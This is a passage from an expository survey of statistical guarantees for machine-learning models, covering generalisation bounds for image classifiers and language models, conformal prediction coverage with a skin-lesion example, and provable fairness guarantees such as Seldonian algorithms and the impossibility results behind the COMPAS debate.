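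A bound computed from training data is suspect if it ignores the model's complexity. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report error bounds for 30 large image classifiers exactly as their developers released them, including a bound just under 50% for a network with a test error of 24%. The method divides the space of images into regions and counts the training images in each. With the simplest division, it adds the same penalty of 36.65 percentage points to every network's training error. A model that had memorised the training images and answered wrongly on everything else would have a training error of zero, so the formula would bound its true error at about 37%, when the true figure would be close to 100%. The formula therefore cannot be a valid bound for models fitted to those images, and the reported bounds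 should not count as guarantees.

### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Random guessing is wrong about 99.99% of the time, so researchers call a bound on next-token error non-vacuous if it is lower than that. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained the earliest such bounds in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024, first released in December 2023). They trained a network with the architecture of GPT-2 small (124 million weights) so that a short list of numbers could describe everything it had learned. They proved that the compressed model's first choice is wrong for at most 96.41% of the tokens in a new document, on average, and that the right token is missing from its top 100 choices at most 58.34% of the time. For the same architecture trained normally, the bound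 was vacuous.

The compressed model often produced ungrammatical text, so the bound applied to a model too poor to use. Lotfi and colleagues had to compress the model so heavily because n in the formula was the number of documents, which is far smaller than the number of tokens. They could not count tokens because tokens in the same document depend on one another.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, removed this restriction with an inequality for sequences in which each item may depend on the earlier ones. This let them count all 1.2 trillion tokens of a public data set as data points, and so allow much bigger model files. They used versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 that others had already compressed to 2 bits per weight and that still write well. The upper limit on next-token error was 47.5% for the version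 with 7 billion weights and 58.3% for the one with 70 billion. The bigger model has the higher limit, even though it predicts text better, because its file is ten times as long. At 2 bits per weight, the description-length formula adds roughly 6 points to the limit for the smaller model and 20 for the larger.

Counting tokens gives a narrower guarantee. The bound averages over contexts already in the data set, with only the next token drawn afresh, so it does not cover new documents. Lotfi and colleagues argue that most contexts allow many continuations, so a model could not do well by memorising the ones it saw. They also find that an estimate of the quantity they bound correlates closely (97.9%) with the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks. This is good evidence that the quantity is meaningful, but the proof still does not extend to new contexts.

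Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bounded a different quantity, the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. In their worked example of a typical model, the training loss is about 2, equivalent to choosing among 7 equally likely tokens. The bound adds about 1.8 to the loss, which raises the number of tokens to about 45, compared with 50,000 for random guessing. They computed bounds for the Pythia models, whose training data are public, and found that the bounds become tighter as models and training data grow together, partly because a larger model's loss varies less from token to token. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), which measures complexity by the features active inside a model, gives a weaker guarantee, limiting the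 loss of GPT-2 small to 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for guessing.

These numbers would be of little use to somebody relying on a model's answers, because a model can make a next-token error by choosing a harmless synonym, and it can make a false statement using only likely tokens.

Other recent bounds apply to whole tasks. They are possible because the file format may include anything fixed before the analyst saw the data, even an entire pretrained model, so only later changes count towards b. The change can be as small as an instruction added to the input, as in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025). But a prompt of 50 tokens still takes about 780 bits if all tokens are equally likely, which means a penalty of 52 percentage points on 1,000 examples. The paper therefore uses priors that favour some prompts over others.

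Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied the idea to Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. They first trained a "teacher" version by rewarding answers to problems that a program could verify. They then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded each of these to one of five levels. The student's changes took up about 15,000 times less space than the teacher's, and the student kept 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. They bounded the student's chance of correctly answering a new question from the same source, a quantity that users care about. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11% of the student's actual score and 9 to 51% above the original model's score.

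Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, adapted five existing safety judges, models that decide whether another model's output is safe, to four collections of labelled examples. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion weights. LoRA, the usual way of adapting such models, adds so many adjustable numbers that the bound was vacuous every time, even with 300,000 examples. Their version can store the changes to an 8-billion-weight judge in 80 bits. Nearly all of the reduction comes from adjusting far fewer numbers, as few as one for each of the judge's 32 layers. They also use a single scale factor to turn the rounded numbers back into weights, because a separate factor for each layer would take 512 bits. On BeaverTails, the largest collection, they proved that the error rate is at most 17 to 23%, depending on the judge. The compact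 judges had test error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than judges adapted with LoRA.

These are the most useful training-data bounds for language models so far, but a judge that may be wrong about one output in five is hardly reassuring. The bounds also require the base model to be independent of the data used to compute them. Zhu and colleagues took their mathematics questions from a public collection, and a recent base model may well have been pretrained on some of them. If it was, the file format was not fixed before anyone saw the data, and the proof fails. A public test set has the same weakness, but its owner can write new questions.

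### What a training-data bound adds to a test set

Compressing a model adds very little to the guarantee when labelled cases are plentiful. If an analyst tests the model on data that played no part in choosing it, the bound no longer depends on file size, and only the Hoeffding term remains. In three of Zhu and colleagues' four subjects, the penalty for generalising from the training questions was 7 to 8 points. Their smallest collection has about 439,000 questions. If they had set aside 5,000 of them, about 1%, for testing, the penalty would have been 1.7 points, and they would not have needed to compress the teacher.

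Bazinet and colleagues compared the approaches on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (photographs of objects). They bounded a network's error by bounding the error of a simpler stand-in model and adding the disagreement between the two. The tightest bounds came from a stand-in trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest.

| How they bounded the stand-in | Limit on the network's error, MNIST | Limit on the network's error, CIFAR10 |
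|---|---|---|
| Testing on held-out cases | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Compression | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Measured test error, for comparison | 0.50% | 5.84% |

Even the bounds in the first row are loose. If the measured errors came from 10,000 test images, the exact binomial bound would give limits of about 0.7% and 6.4% at the same 99% confidence. The compression and PAC-Bayes bounds also rely partly on held-out data. To keep the penalties small, the stand-ins were first trained on 20 to 70% of the data, and only what they learned from the rest counted as complexity. On CIFAR10, the model with the best compression bound improved little, if at all, after this first stage, so the remaining data essentially served as a test set.

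The better argument for training-data bounds is that labels may be scarce. Lamb and colleagues make it for safety data, and their smallest collection has only 792 examples. But a small n also makes the complexity penalty large. With 792 examples and a file of 80 bits, the description-length formula adds 19 points. Holding out half of the examples and testing on them once would add 6. Training on everything gives the better guarantee only if the extra 396 examples make the judge more than 13 points more accurate, which seems unlikely when training can change only 80 bits. (They use a sharper formula than this one, but sharper formulas exist for test sets too.)

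Their other argument is harder to answer. A test result depends only on the number of mistakes and the number of cases, so it doesn't explain why a model generalises. Across the judges and collections they tried, the length of the file predicted the tightness of the guarantee much better than the size of the underlying model did. This is useful to people who design models, even if a test could provide a better guarantee.

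The bound is of little use to the lender. The lender's 200,000 past loans all went to people whom somebody had approved, so a bound computed from them would cover only applicants of that kind, however small the model's file is. The lender also approved some applicants at random. Their outcomes represent all applicants, so the lender can simply test the model on them.

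## Coverage guarantees from conformal prediction

An error rate describes all of a model's answers together, so someone who receives one answer can't tell from that rate whether the model was nearly certain or close to guessing. Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in the 1990s, gives that person a set of possible answers instead of one. The set is usually small when the model is confident and larger when it is not. A theorem guarantees that the set contains the true answer in a chosen share of cases, called the coverage, such as 90%. The theorem holds for any model, including those too complicated to analyse.

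### From scores to sets

Suppose a hospital has a model that examines a photograph of a skin lesion and divides its probability among seven conditions, including melanoma and nevus (an ordinary mole). The hospital also has 999 calibration images, which are images with known diagnoses that played no part in training, and it wants 90% coverage. The usual version of the method, split conformal prediction, takes only a few lines of code, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) show in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*:

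1. Give each calibration image a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true condition. If the lesion was a melanoma and the model gave melanoma 30%, the score is 0.7. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the 999 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 900th smallest as the threshold. In general its rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the permitted share of misses.
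4. For a new image, work out the score that each of the seven conditions would have if it were the true one, and output every condition whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every condition to which the model assigns a probability of at least 15%. If the model assigns 97% to nevus for an image, the set contains only nevus. If it assigns 45% to nevus, 35% to melanoma and less than 15% to each of the others, the set contains nevus and melanoma. When the answer is a number, such as how much of a loan a borrower will repay, the score can be the gap between the prediction and the outcome. The set is then an interval centered on the prediction.

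### The ranking argument

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are files drawn at random from a cabinet without replacement, even though each draw changes the odds for the next. Patients listed by date are not exchangeable if the hospital bought a different camera halfway through the year.

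Scoring the new image with its true but unknown condition gives 1,000 scores, including the 999 from the calibration images. The model was fixed before the hospital looked at any of these images, so the scores are exchangeable too. Without ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set contains the true condition if the new score is no higher than the 900th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when fewer than 900 calibration scores lie below the new score, which puts it among the lowest 900 of the 1,000. The probability is 900 in 1,000, or 90%.

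*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the general result that, without ties, average coverage is never below the target and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases. With 999 calibration cases and a 90% target, coverage must therefore be between 90.0% and 90.1%, and here it is exactly 90% because 90% of 1,000 is a whole number. Ties can only raise coverage. The guarantee also holds for very small samples, but the output may be useless. With eight calibration cases and the same target, the formula calls for the ninth smallest score, which does not exist, so the method outputs every possible answer. Getting anything useful takes at least nine calibration cases for a 90% target and at least 99 for a 99% target.

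### What the theorem leaves open

The proof uses only the ranks of the model's scores, so it doesn't depend on the number of weights, which made most bounds computed from training data vacuous. The guarantee holds even for a bad model. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, each set is a random selection of answers that is large enough to reach 90% coverage.

The theorem therefore does not limit the size of the sets. A rule that ignores the image, outputs all seven conditions 90% of the time and outputs nothing otherwise also has 90% coverage. A hospital that reports its coverage should also report the sizes of its sets. Both depend on the choice of score. That choice is unavoidable because any method with guaranteed coverage for all exchangeable data is equivalent to conformal prediction with some score. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis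 Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a short proof of this equivalence.

Sets are least useful when there are only two possible answers. The lender's model was right about 97% of its test applicants, so sets would help only at a higher target, such as 99%. The method would reach that target by giving both answers, "may repay or may default", for doubtful applicants, and the lender would still have to decide what to do about them. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) ran into this problem in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* when they grouped seven skin conditions into benign and malignant. Most of the sets became uninformative, because a set with conditions of both kinds does not help a doctor decide on treatment.

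### One unlucky calibration sample

The 90% is an average over both the new cases that might arrive and the calibration samples the hospital might have collected. But the hospital collects one sample and uses the resulting threshold for every patient. If the 999 images happened to be unusually easy, the threshold is too low, and coverage stays below 90% until somebody recalibrates the system.

If cases are independent and their scores have no ties, the coverage from one calibration sample follows a Beta distribution. With 999 cases and a 90% target, its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is just under 1 percentage point. Nearly half of such samples give coverage below 90%, though seldom below 88%. Coverage varies more with smaller samples. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, warn that a user who asks for 90% may get closer to 85%.

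The hospital can protect itself by aiming for higher coverage. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe adding a safety margin equal to the penalty in Hoeffding's bound for test errors. For 999 cases and a failure probability of 1%, the margin is 4.8 percentage points, so the hospital would have to aim for 94.8% and use the 949th smallest score. As with test sets, the exact calculation is less conservative, and the 922nd smallest score is enough. Both calculations need independent cases, because exchangeability alone does not limit the chance of a badly unrepresentative calibration sample.

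Another drawback of split conformal prediction is that the calibration cases can't be used for training. Full conformal prediction avoids this by refitting the model for every possible answer to every new case. It has the same average coverage, but Bian and Barber proved that it can't guarantee good coverage for most data sets without further assumptions. They constructed learning algorithms for which, at a 90% target, about one data set in ten produces intervals that almost always miss. These algorithms may be unusual, since Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu found that full conformal prediction gave steadier coverage than the split version on standard image collections. The split version still seems the better choice for a system that someone is accountable for, because its owner can calculate how far an unlucky calibration sample is likely to lower coverage.

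### What the average over people hides

All of these guarantees concern marginal coverage, the share of all cases for which the true answer lies in the predicted set. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. If the sets always contain the true answer for group A and never for group B, marginal coverage is 90% and the guarantee holds. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) give the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's statements could have 95% coverage overall and be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older patients.

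This can happen because the method applies one threshold to everyone. If every score in group B is higher than every score in group A, the 900th smallest of the 999 scores lies near the top of group A's range, so the method excludes the true answer for nearly everyone in group B. The lender that kept refusing the same 200 creditworthy people had a similar problem, and its average also looked fine.

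Mehrtens and colleagues trained five neural networks on HAM10K, a collection of photographs of seven skin conditions. The networks were right about 78% of the time. The researchers calibrated each network on ten random samples of 500 images. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for nevus, which is common and usually harmless, and below it for each of the other six conditions, including melanoma. The prediction set for a patient with melanoma was therefore more likely to omit melanoma than the overall guarantee suggests.

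The result is more worrying because the experiment used adaptive prediction sets, a type of score meant to avoid low coverage on hard cases. A better score therefore doesn't necessarily protect rare conditions. The result also means that overall coverage would fall if melanoma became a larger share of the cases.

### The impossibility theorem

Conditional coverage is the share of prediction sets that contain the true answer among cases with particular features. Ideally it would be at least 90% for every combination of features, whatever the population is like. Vovk (2012) and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman (2014) proved that only useless methods can guarantee this when features vary continuously, as exact measurements do.

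The recent proof by Tibshirani and colleagues shows why. It considers a patient whose exact combination of features has probability zero, so no calibration case will share it. It then compares the real population with an imagined one that is identical, except that patients with exactly these features have one of the seven conditions picked at random, with equal chances. Calibration data from the two populations look the same, so the method must treat this patient the same way in both. In the imagined population, the set must contain a randomly picked condition at least 90% of the time, so it must include on average at least 90% of the conditions, or 6.3 of the seven. The same minimum applies in the real population, even if the patient's diagnosis is obvious. For this patient, the method is no better than a rule that outputs all seven conditions nine times in ten and otherwise none. If the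 answer is instead a number with no upper or lower limit, the average length of the interval is infinite.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, for example 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude method is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Misses then affect at most 0.5% of the population, so even if they all fall in one subgroup of 10%, they affect at most 5% of it. But sets with 99.5% coverage are usually much larger than sets with 95%. Barber and colleagues proved that any method with the weaker guarantee produces sets about as large, on average, as the crude method or a simple variant of it.

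Both results concern guarantees that must hold for every possible distribution. A hospital that is willing to assume that similar patients have similar diagnoses can rule out the imagined population, but its guarantee then depends on that assumption. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) describes the choice as one between assuming some structure in the data and accepting a guarantee that holds only in the limit of large samples. For one method that gives the most similar calibration cases more weight, it shows that the error in conditional coverage shrinks roughly in proportion to

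(log n / n)^( s / (2s + d) )

where d is the number of features and s measures how smoothly outcomes vary with them. With ten features and s = 1, the exponent is 1/12, so halving the error takes more than 4,000 times as many cases. The other common approach, according to *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026), is to keep the ordinary calibration step and design a better score. This can work well, but the skin images show that it can also fail.

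### Coverage for chosen groups

Coverage in "every subgroup" would have to hold even for subgroups that nobody would think of defining, such as people who have nothing in common except that the model does badly on them. A patient would more reasonably ask about coverage for people like themselves. If the hospital names the groups in advance, a guarantee for each of them becomes possible.

When the groups don't overlap, the hospital can calibrate each one separately, and the ranking argument then applies within each group. The same approach works for grouping patients by their true condition, even though nobody knows a new patient's condition. The hospital computes a threshold from the melanoma images, uses it to decide whether melanoma belongs in the set, and does the same for the other six conditions. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) points out that coverage still holds when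 the group sizes change, provided the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. Groups with equal coverage may still be treated unequally, because one may get larger and less useful sets.

Calibrating separately for each condition is difficult when a condition is rare. If only five calibration images show it, the 90% rule sets the threshold at the sixth smallest of five scores. No such score exists, so the method has to include that condition in every set. Mehrtens and colleagues note that separate calibration for every combination of condition, skin colour and sex may need more images than anyone can collect, and that a hospital with so many images might do better to train the model on them. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) offers a compromise, which is to guarantee a weighted average of the coverage of different classes. A hospital could give melanoma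 as much weight as nevus, however rare melanoma is. But high coverage for one condition can still offset low coverage for another in the average.

Groups can also overlap, since a patient may be both under 25 and dark-skinned. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for every listed group that the patient belongs to and use the highest. How small the prediction sets are depends on how rich the list of groups is, as measured by its VC dimension, which is also used to measure the flexibility of a family of models. The sets are close to the best of their kind if the VC dimension is much smaller than the number of calibration cases in the smallest group. If it is more than about twice the total number of cases, the method can do no better than the crude approach of aiming for 99.5%. With ten features, the list of all groups of the form "everyone within a certain distance of a certain patient"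 has a VC dimension of only 11. But that list contains infinitely many groups, and Barber and colleagues left open how to find the highest threshold efficiently.

Later methods calibrate overlapping groups together. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) tested its method on simulated data with four overlapping, irregularly shaped groups. Both this method and an earlier one achieved accurate coverage in the groups, while standard split conformal prediction did worse. The simulation shows that such methods can work when given the right groups, but the owner of a real system may not know which groups those are.

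Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, try to avoid naming groups. They treat the miss rate as varying from patient to patient, smooth it over similar patients, and limit an average that penalises concentrated misses. In the main version, this average is the root mean square (the square root of the average squared miss rate). If every patient has a 10% chance of a miss, the root mean square is 10%. If a tenth of patients are always missed and the others never, the ordinary average is still 10%, but the root mean square is about 32%, so a limit of 10% would rule this out. The same limit would still allow a method to miss 1% of patients every time if it never missed the others. The guarantee improves on marginal coverage and holds for finite samples and any distribution, but it does not protect very small groups.

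### The price of a certificate for each group

A doctor with little time may decide to act only when the set contains a single condition. Mehrtens and colleagues found publications that used conformal prediction this way, which they consider a mistake. The 90% guarantee applies to all sets taken together, and in their experiment coverage differed widely between sets of different sizes. For this purpose they recommend selective prediction, in which the model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and leaves the other cases to a person. The guarantee then applies to the cases the model answers, which are the ones the doctor acts on.

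*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many answered cases such a guarantee needs. Its example requires that at least 90% of answers be correct in every certified group, with a failure probability of 5% for all the groups together. The certificate comes from the exact binomial bound on the error rate. Even a good model can fail to get a certificate because of an unlucky sample, so the paper also calculates the chance of getting one, which it calls availability, and sets it at 80%.

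Certifying a single group requires 179 cases if the model's true error rate is 5%. The group gets its certificate if the model makes at most 11 mistakes on those cases, and a model with that error rate makes about nine on average. With several groups, each gets an equal share of the 5% failure probability, so the test becomes stricter.

| Groups | True error rate | Answered cases needed in each group |
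|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Going from one group to fifty multiplies the cases needed per group by only 2.5, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. The total still rises from 179 to 22,500. A true error rate close to the limit increases the cases needed per group far more. Telling a 9% error rate from the 10% limit takes about thirty times as many cases as telling 5% from 10%.

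The lender has 10,000 applicants a year. To give each of fifty equal groups an 80% chance of getting a certificate, it would need more than two years of applications at a 5% error rate and 67 years at a 9% error rate, even if the model answered every application and the lender learned every outcome. About ten of the fifty groups would still not get a certificate. If the groups' results are independent, the chance that all fifty get one is about 1 in 70,000.

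Priye and colleagues suggest merging groups so that a certificate covers more cases. In simulations, a planner given the true error rates certified, on average, 15.7 percentage points more of the cases than a simple rule that balanced the sizes of the merged groups. A planner that estimated the error rates gained only 0.5 points over the same rule. Using separate data to choose between candidate groupings raised that gain to 6 points. Compared with a stronger baseline that merged groups in random order, however, the average gain was only about 2 points and the median gain was zero.

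Merging groups also loses some of the protection that separate certificates provide. If the lender merged its cash earners with a larger group of salaried applicants, the combined group could easily pass while the model still misjudged the cash earners. The groups that most need their own certificate are often small and have high error rates, and such groups are the hardest to certify.

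## Fairness guarantees

A lender that wrongly refuses cash earners could try to prove a limit on its mistakes in that group. It could also try to prove that it treats cash earners and salaried applicants alike. A proof of equal treatment is called a fairness guarantee, and it depends on how "alike" is defined. Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions, many of which conflict.

### Four definitions

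Suppose the lender's model gives every applicant a predicted probability of default, the lender refuses everyone above a cut-off, and a regulator wants to compare groups A and B. These are the main definitions of fairness it could use:

- Demographic parity: the lender approves the same share of each group, so Pr(approved | A) = Pr(approved | B).
- Equalised odds: among applicants who would repay, the lender approves the same share of each group, and likewise among those who would default. In symbols, Pr(approved | A, would repay) = Pr(approved | B, would repay), and the same equation holds with "would default".
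- Calibration within groups: of the applicants in A with a predicted risk of 10%, 10% default. The same is true in B, and for every other predicted risk.
- Individual fairness: for any two applicants x and y, the difference between their chances of approval is at most d(x, y), a number from 0 to 1 that measures how different they are for the purpose of lending.

Deleting group membership from the data does not ensure any of these, because other inputs, such as an address, can reveal the group.

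Demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups, is the easiest to check because the lender doesn't have to wait for outcomes. But Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a lender can satisfy it while choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in another. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect model whenever the groups default at different rates. The paper proposes equalised odds, which a perfect model always satisfies. It requires equal approval rates across groups among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies only to applicants who would repay.

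Calibration makes a score mean the same thing in both groups, but a calibrated score can still fail to distinguish between people in the same group. If half of group A and a fifth of group B would default, a model that predicts 50% for everyone in A and 20% for everyone in B is perfectly calibrated. A lender that refuses applicants with a predicted risk above 30% would then refuse all of group A.

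*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) introduced individual fairness, which requires that similar people have similar chances of each outcome. An ordinary cut-off violates it, because two nearly identical applicants on either side of the line have approval chances of 100% and 0%. To satisfy it, a lender would have to decide close cases partly by lottery. Someone also has to supply the distance d, which measures how different two applicants are. Dwork and colleagues suggest a regulator or a civil rights organisation. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that in a large population even writing down a suitable distance may be infeasible, and that no method can guarantee individual fairness from a sample alone. Most provable fairness guarantees therefore concern groups.

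### How a measure becomes a guarantee

A lender can train a model to satisfy a fairness limit on past data, but the model may still break the limit on new applicants. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), proposed a family of algorithms that control this risk. They called them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. For the lender, such an algorithm would work as follows:

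1. The lender states a limit and a failure probability. For example, among people who would repay, the refusal rates for men and women may differ by at most 5 percentage points, with a failure probability of 5%.
2. The algorithm splits the data into two parts.
3. It uses one part to find a candidate, an accurate model that also seems likely to pass the coming test.
4. It uses the other part to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's gap between men and women.
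5. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

The guarantee comes entirely from the test, so the search for a candidate can use any method. An early version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), explains that the search must not use the test data. The algorithm also cannot keep testing new candidates on those data until one passes.

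The choice of confidence bound can determine whether the algorithm returns a solution. Suppose the test data include 1,000 men and 1,000 women who would repay, and the model wrongly refuses 2% of each. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the difference between the two rates, gives an upper bound of about 8.6 percentage points, so the algorithm returns no solution. A bound based on Student's t-test is about 1.2 points, which passes easily. But the t-test assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such "reasonable but false assumptions" quasi-Seldonian.

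The 5% failure probability limits how often the whole procedure returns an unfair model, not the share of returned models that are unfair. A run that ends in "no solution found" counts as a success. If every candidate the search could propose were slightly over the limit, up to 5% of runs could still return a model, and all of those models would be unfair.

### Experiments and later versions

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on records of 43,303 students in Brazil, using scores from nine entrance exams to predict each student's average grade over three semesters. Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The difference was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to the team's web page, UMass' *AI Safety*. The team required the average errors for men and women to be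 within 0.05 points of each other, with 95% confidence. Two quasi-Seldonian algorithms met this limit and never returned "no solution found".

In another experiment, the algorithms had to predict whether a student's average would exceed 3.0 while satisfying one of five fairness definitions, including demographic parity and equalised odds. In 250 trials with varying amounts of data, only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five. Two established fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one definition. The Seldonian algorithms lost little accuracy, but they had far more data with known outcomes than the lender has from its 1,000 randomly approved applicants.

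An algorithm that always returned "no solution found" would satisfy any guarantee but be useless. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proves that, under stated assumptions, the probability that one Seldonian algorithm returns a solution approaches 100% as the amount of data grows. The proof doesn't establish how much data a lender would need to get a solution.

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to representations, which are condensed descriptions of people that many later models can use as input. Its method limits the demographic parity gap of every model that could be built on the representation. It tests a representation by training an adversary to guess each person's group from it, since no later model can have a larger gap than the best possible adversary.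 On three data sets, the method kept within the limit in at least 90% of runs, as intended, and nearly always returned a solution. The limits were 4 to 16 percentage points for two groups but 16 to 48 for five, and a limit of 48 points would allow approval rates of 70% and 22%. The proof assumes the best possible adversary, but the experiments used one that was only well trained, so a stronger adversary could reveal a larger gap.

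A firm can often find a less discriminatory model by retraining many times, and *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) gives a rule for when to stop. The firm can stop when, with a chosen confidence, the expected gain from one more attempt is below a chosen amount. Meeting this rule is evidence that the firm searched hard enough by that method, but it doesn't show that the resulting model is fair. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but can't regulate one that somebody else trained. A lender that bought its model could still run the algorithm's test on it, but the test would not correct a model that failed.

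### Guarantees that exclude each other

A lender might ask for several kinds of fairness at once. Suppose a high-risk lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and half of group A and a fifth of group B would default (the base rates). In both groups, the lender's model refuses 80% of the applicants who would default (the true positive rate), and 80% of those it refuses would default (the precision).

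| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default, refused | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Would repay, refused | 100 | 40 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 20% | 5% |

A refusal is equally reliable in both groups, yet a good borrower in group A is four times as likely to be refused. No better choice of model can avoid this while keeping the two 80% figures and the base rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the equation behind it:

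false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

The false positive rate is the share of good borrowers refused. If precision and the true positive rate are equal across groups but the base rate differs, the false positive rate must differ too.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and true positive rates were equal for the two groups, this difference alone would make the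 false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their three conditions are calibration within groups and two kinds of balance. In the lender's case, balance means that people who would default have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who would repay. All three conditions can hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

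Let x be the average predicted risk of people in a group who would default, and y that of people who would repay. Calibration makes the group's average predicted risk equal its base rate p, so p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, which gives y = (1 − x) × p / (1 − p). In group A, where p is 50%, y = 1 − x. In group B, where p is 20%, y = (1 − x) / 4. Balance requires the same x and y in both groups, which is possible only if x = 1 and y = 0, meaning that prediction is perfect.

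If the lender demands both calibration and balance within very tight limits, a Seldonian algorithm should keep returning "no solution found", because more data will not make the two requirements compatible.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if two groups' data differ at all, a model that passes every test on a finite list still fails some other test. It concludes that no finite checklist can certify fairness. The mathematics is right, but the conclusion depends on counting every difference between the groups as potential unfairness. The test that the model fails may compare something nobody has a reason to equalise. A regulator that wants to prevent a short list of harms can still check for those.

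### Replies to the theorems

The most common reply is that nobody needs exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed small differences between groups in precision, false positive rate and false negative rate (for the lender, the share of defaulters the model misses). They found many models that satisfied all three limits, even with moderately different base rates, and confirmed this on five real data sets. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that nearly satisfying their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The two results are compatible because a tolerance of, say, 5 points can allow models that a much smaller tolerance would exclude.

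A limit on the percentage-point gap between two groups' error rates can still allow a large ratio between them. Suppose 6% of applicants in group A and 3% in group B would default, and a model refuses all of them, but a third of its refusals in each group are wrong. It then refuses 3.2% of the applicants in A who would have repaid and 1.5% of those in B. The gap is within a 2-point limit, but such applicants are twice as likely to be refused in A as in B. ProPublica criticized COMPAS for a ratio of that size.

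Another reply is to require different properties at different stages. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a result by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who showed when a calibrated score can lead to decisions with equal error rates. In the high-risk example, the lender could aim to refuse 80% of defaulters and 10% of good borrowers in each group. Good borrowers would then have the same chance of being refused in both groups, but one refusal in nine would be a mistake in group A, compared with one in three in group B.

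The same 2026 paper allows for base rates to change, since people may change their behaviour in response to a decision rule. It proves that when they do, some rules can achieve equal error rates and equal precision together. Chouldechova's equation implies that an imperfect rule can do this only if the groups end up with equal base rates. This result could matter for policy, but a lender can't use past records to promise that its rule will achieve both kinds of equality.

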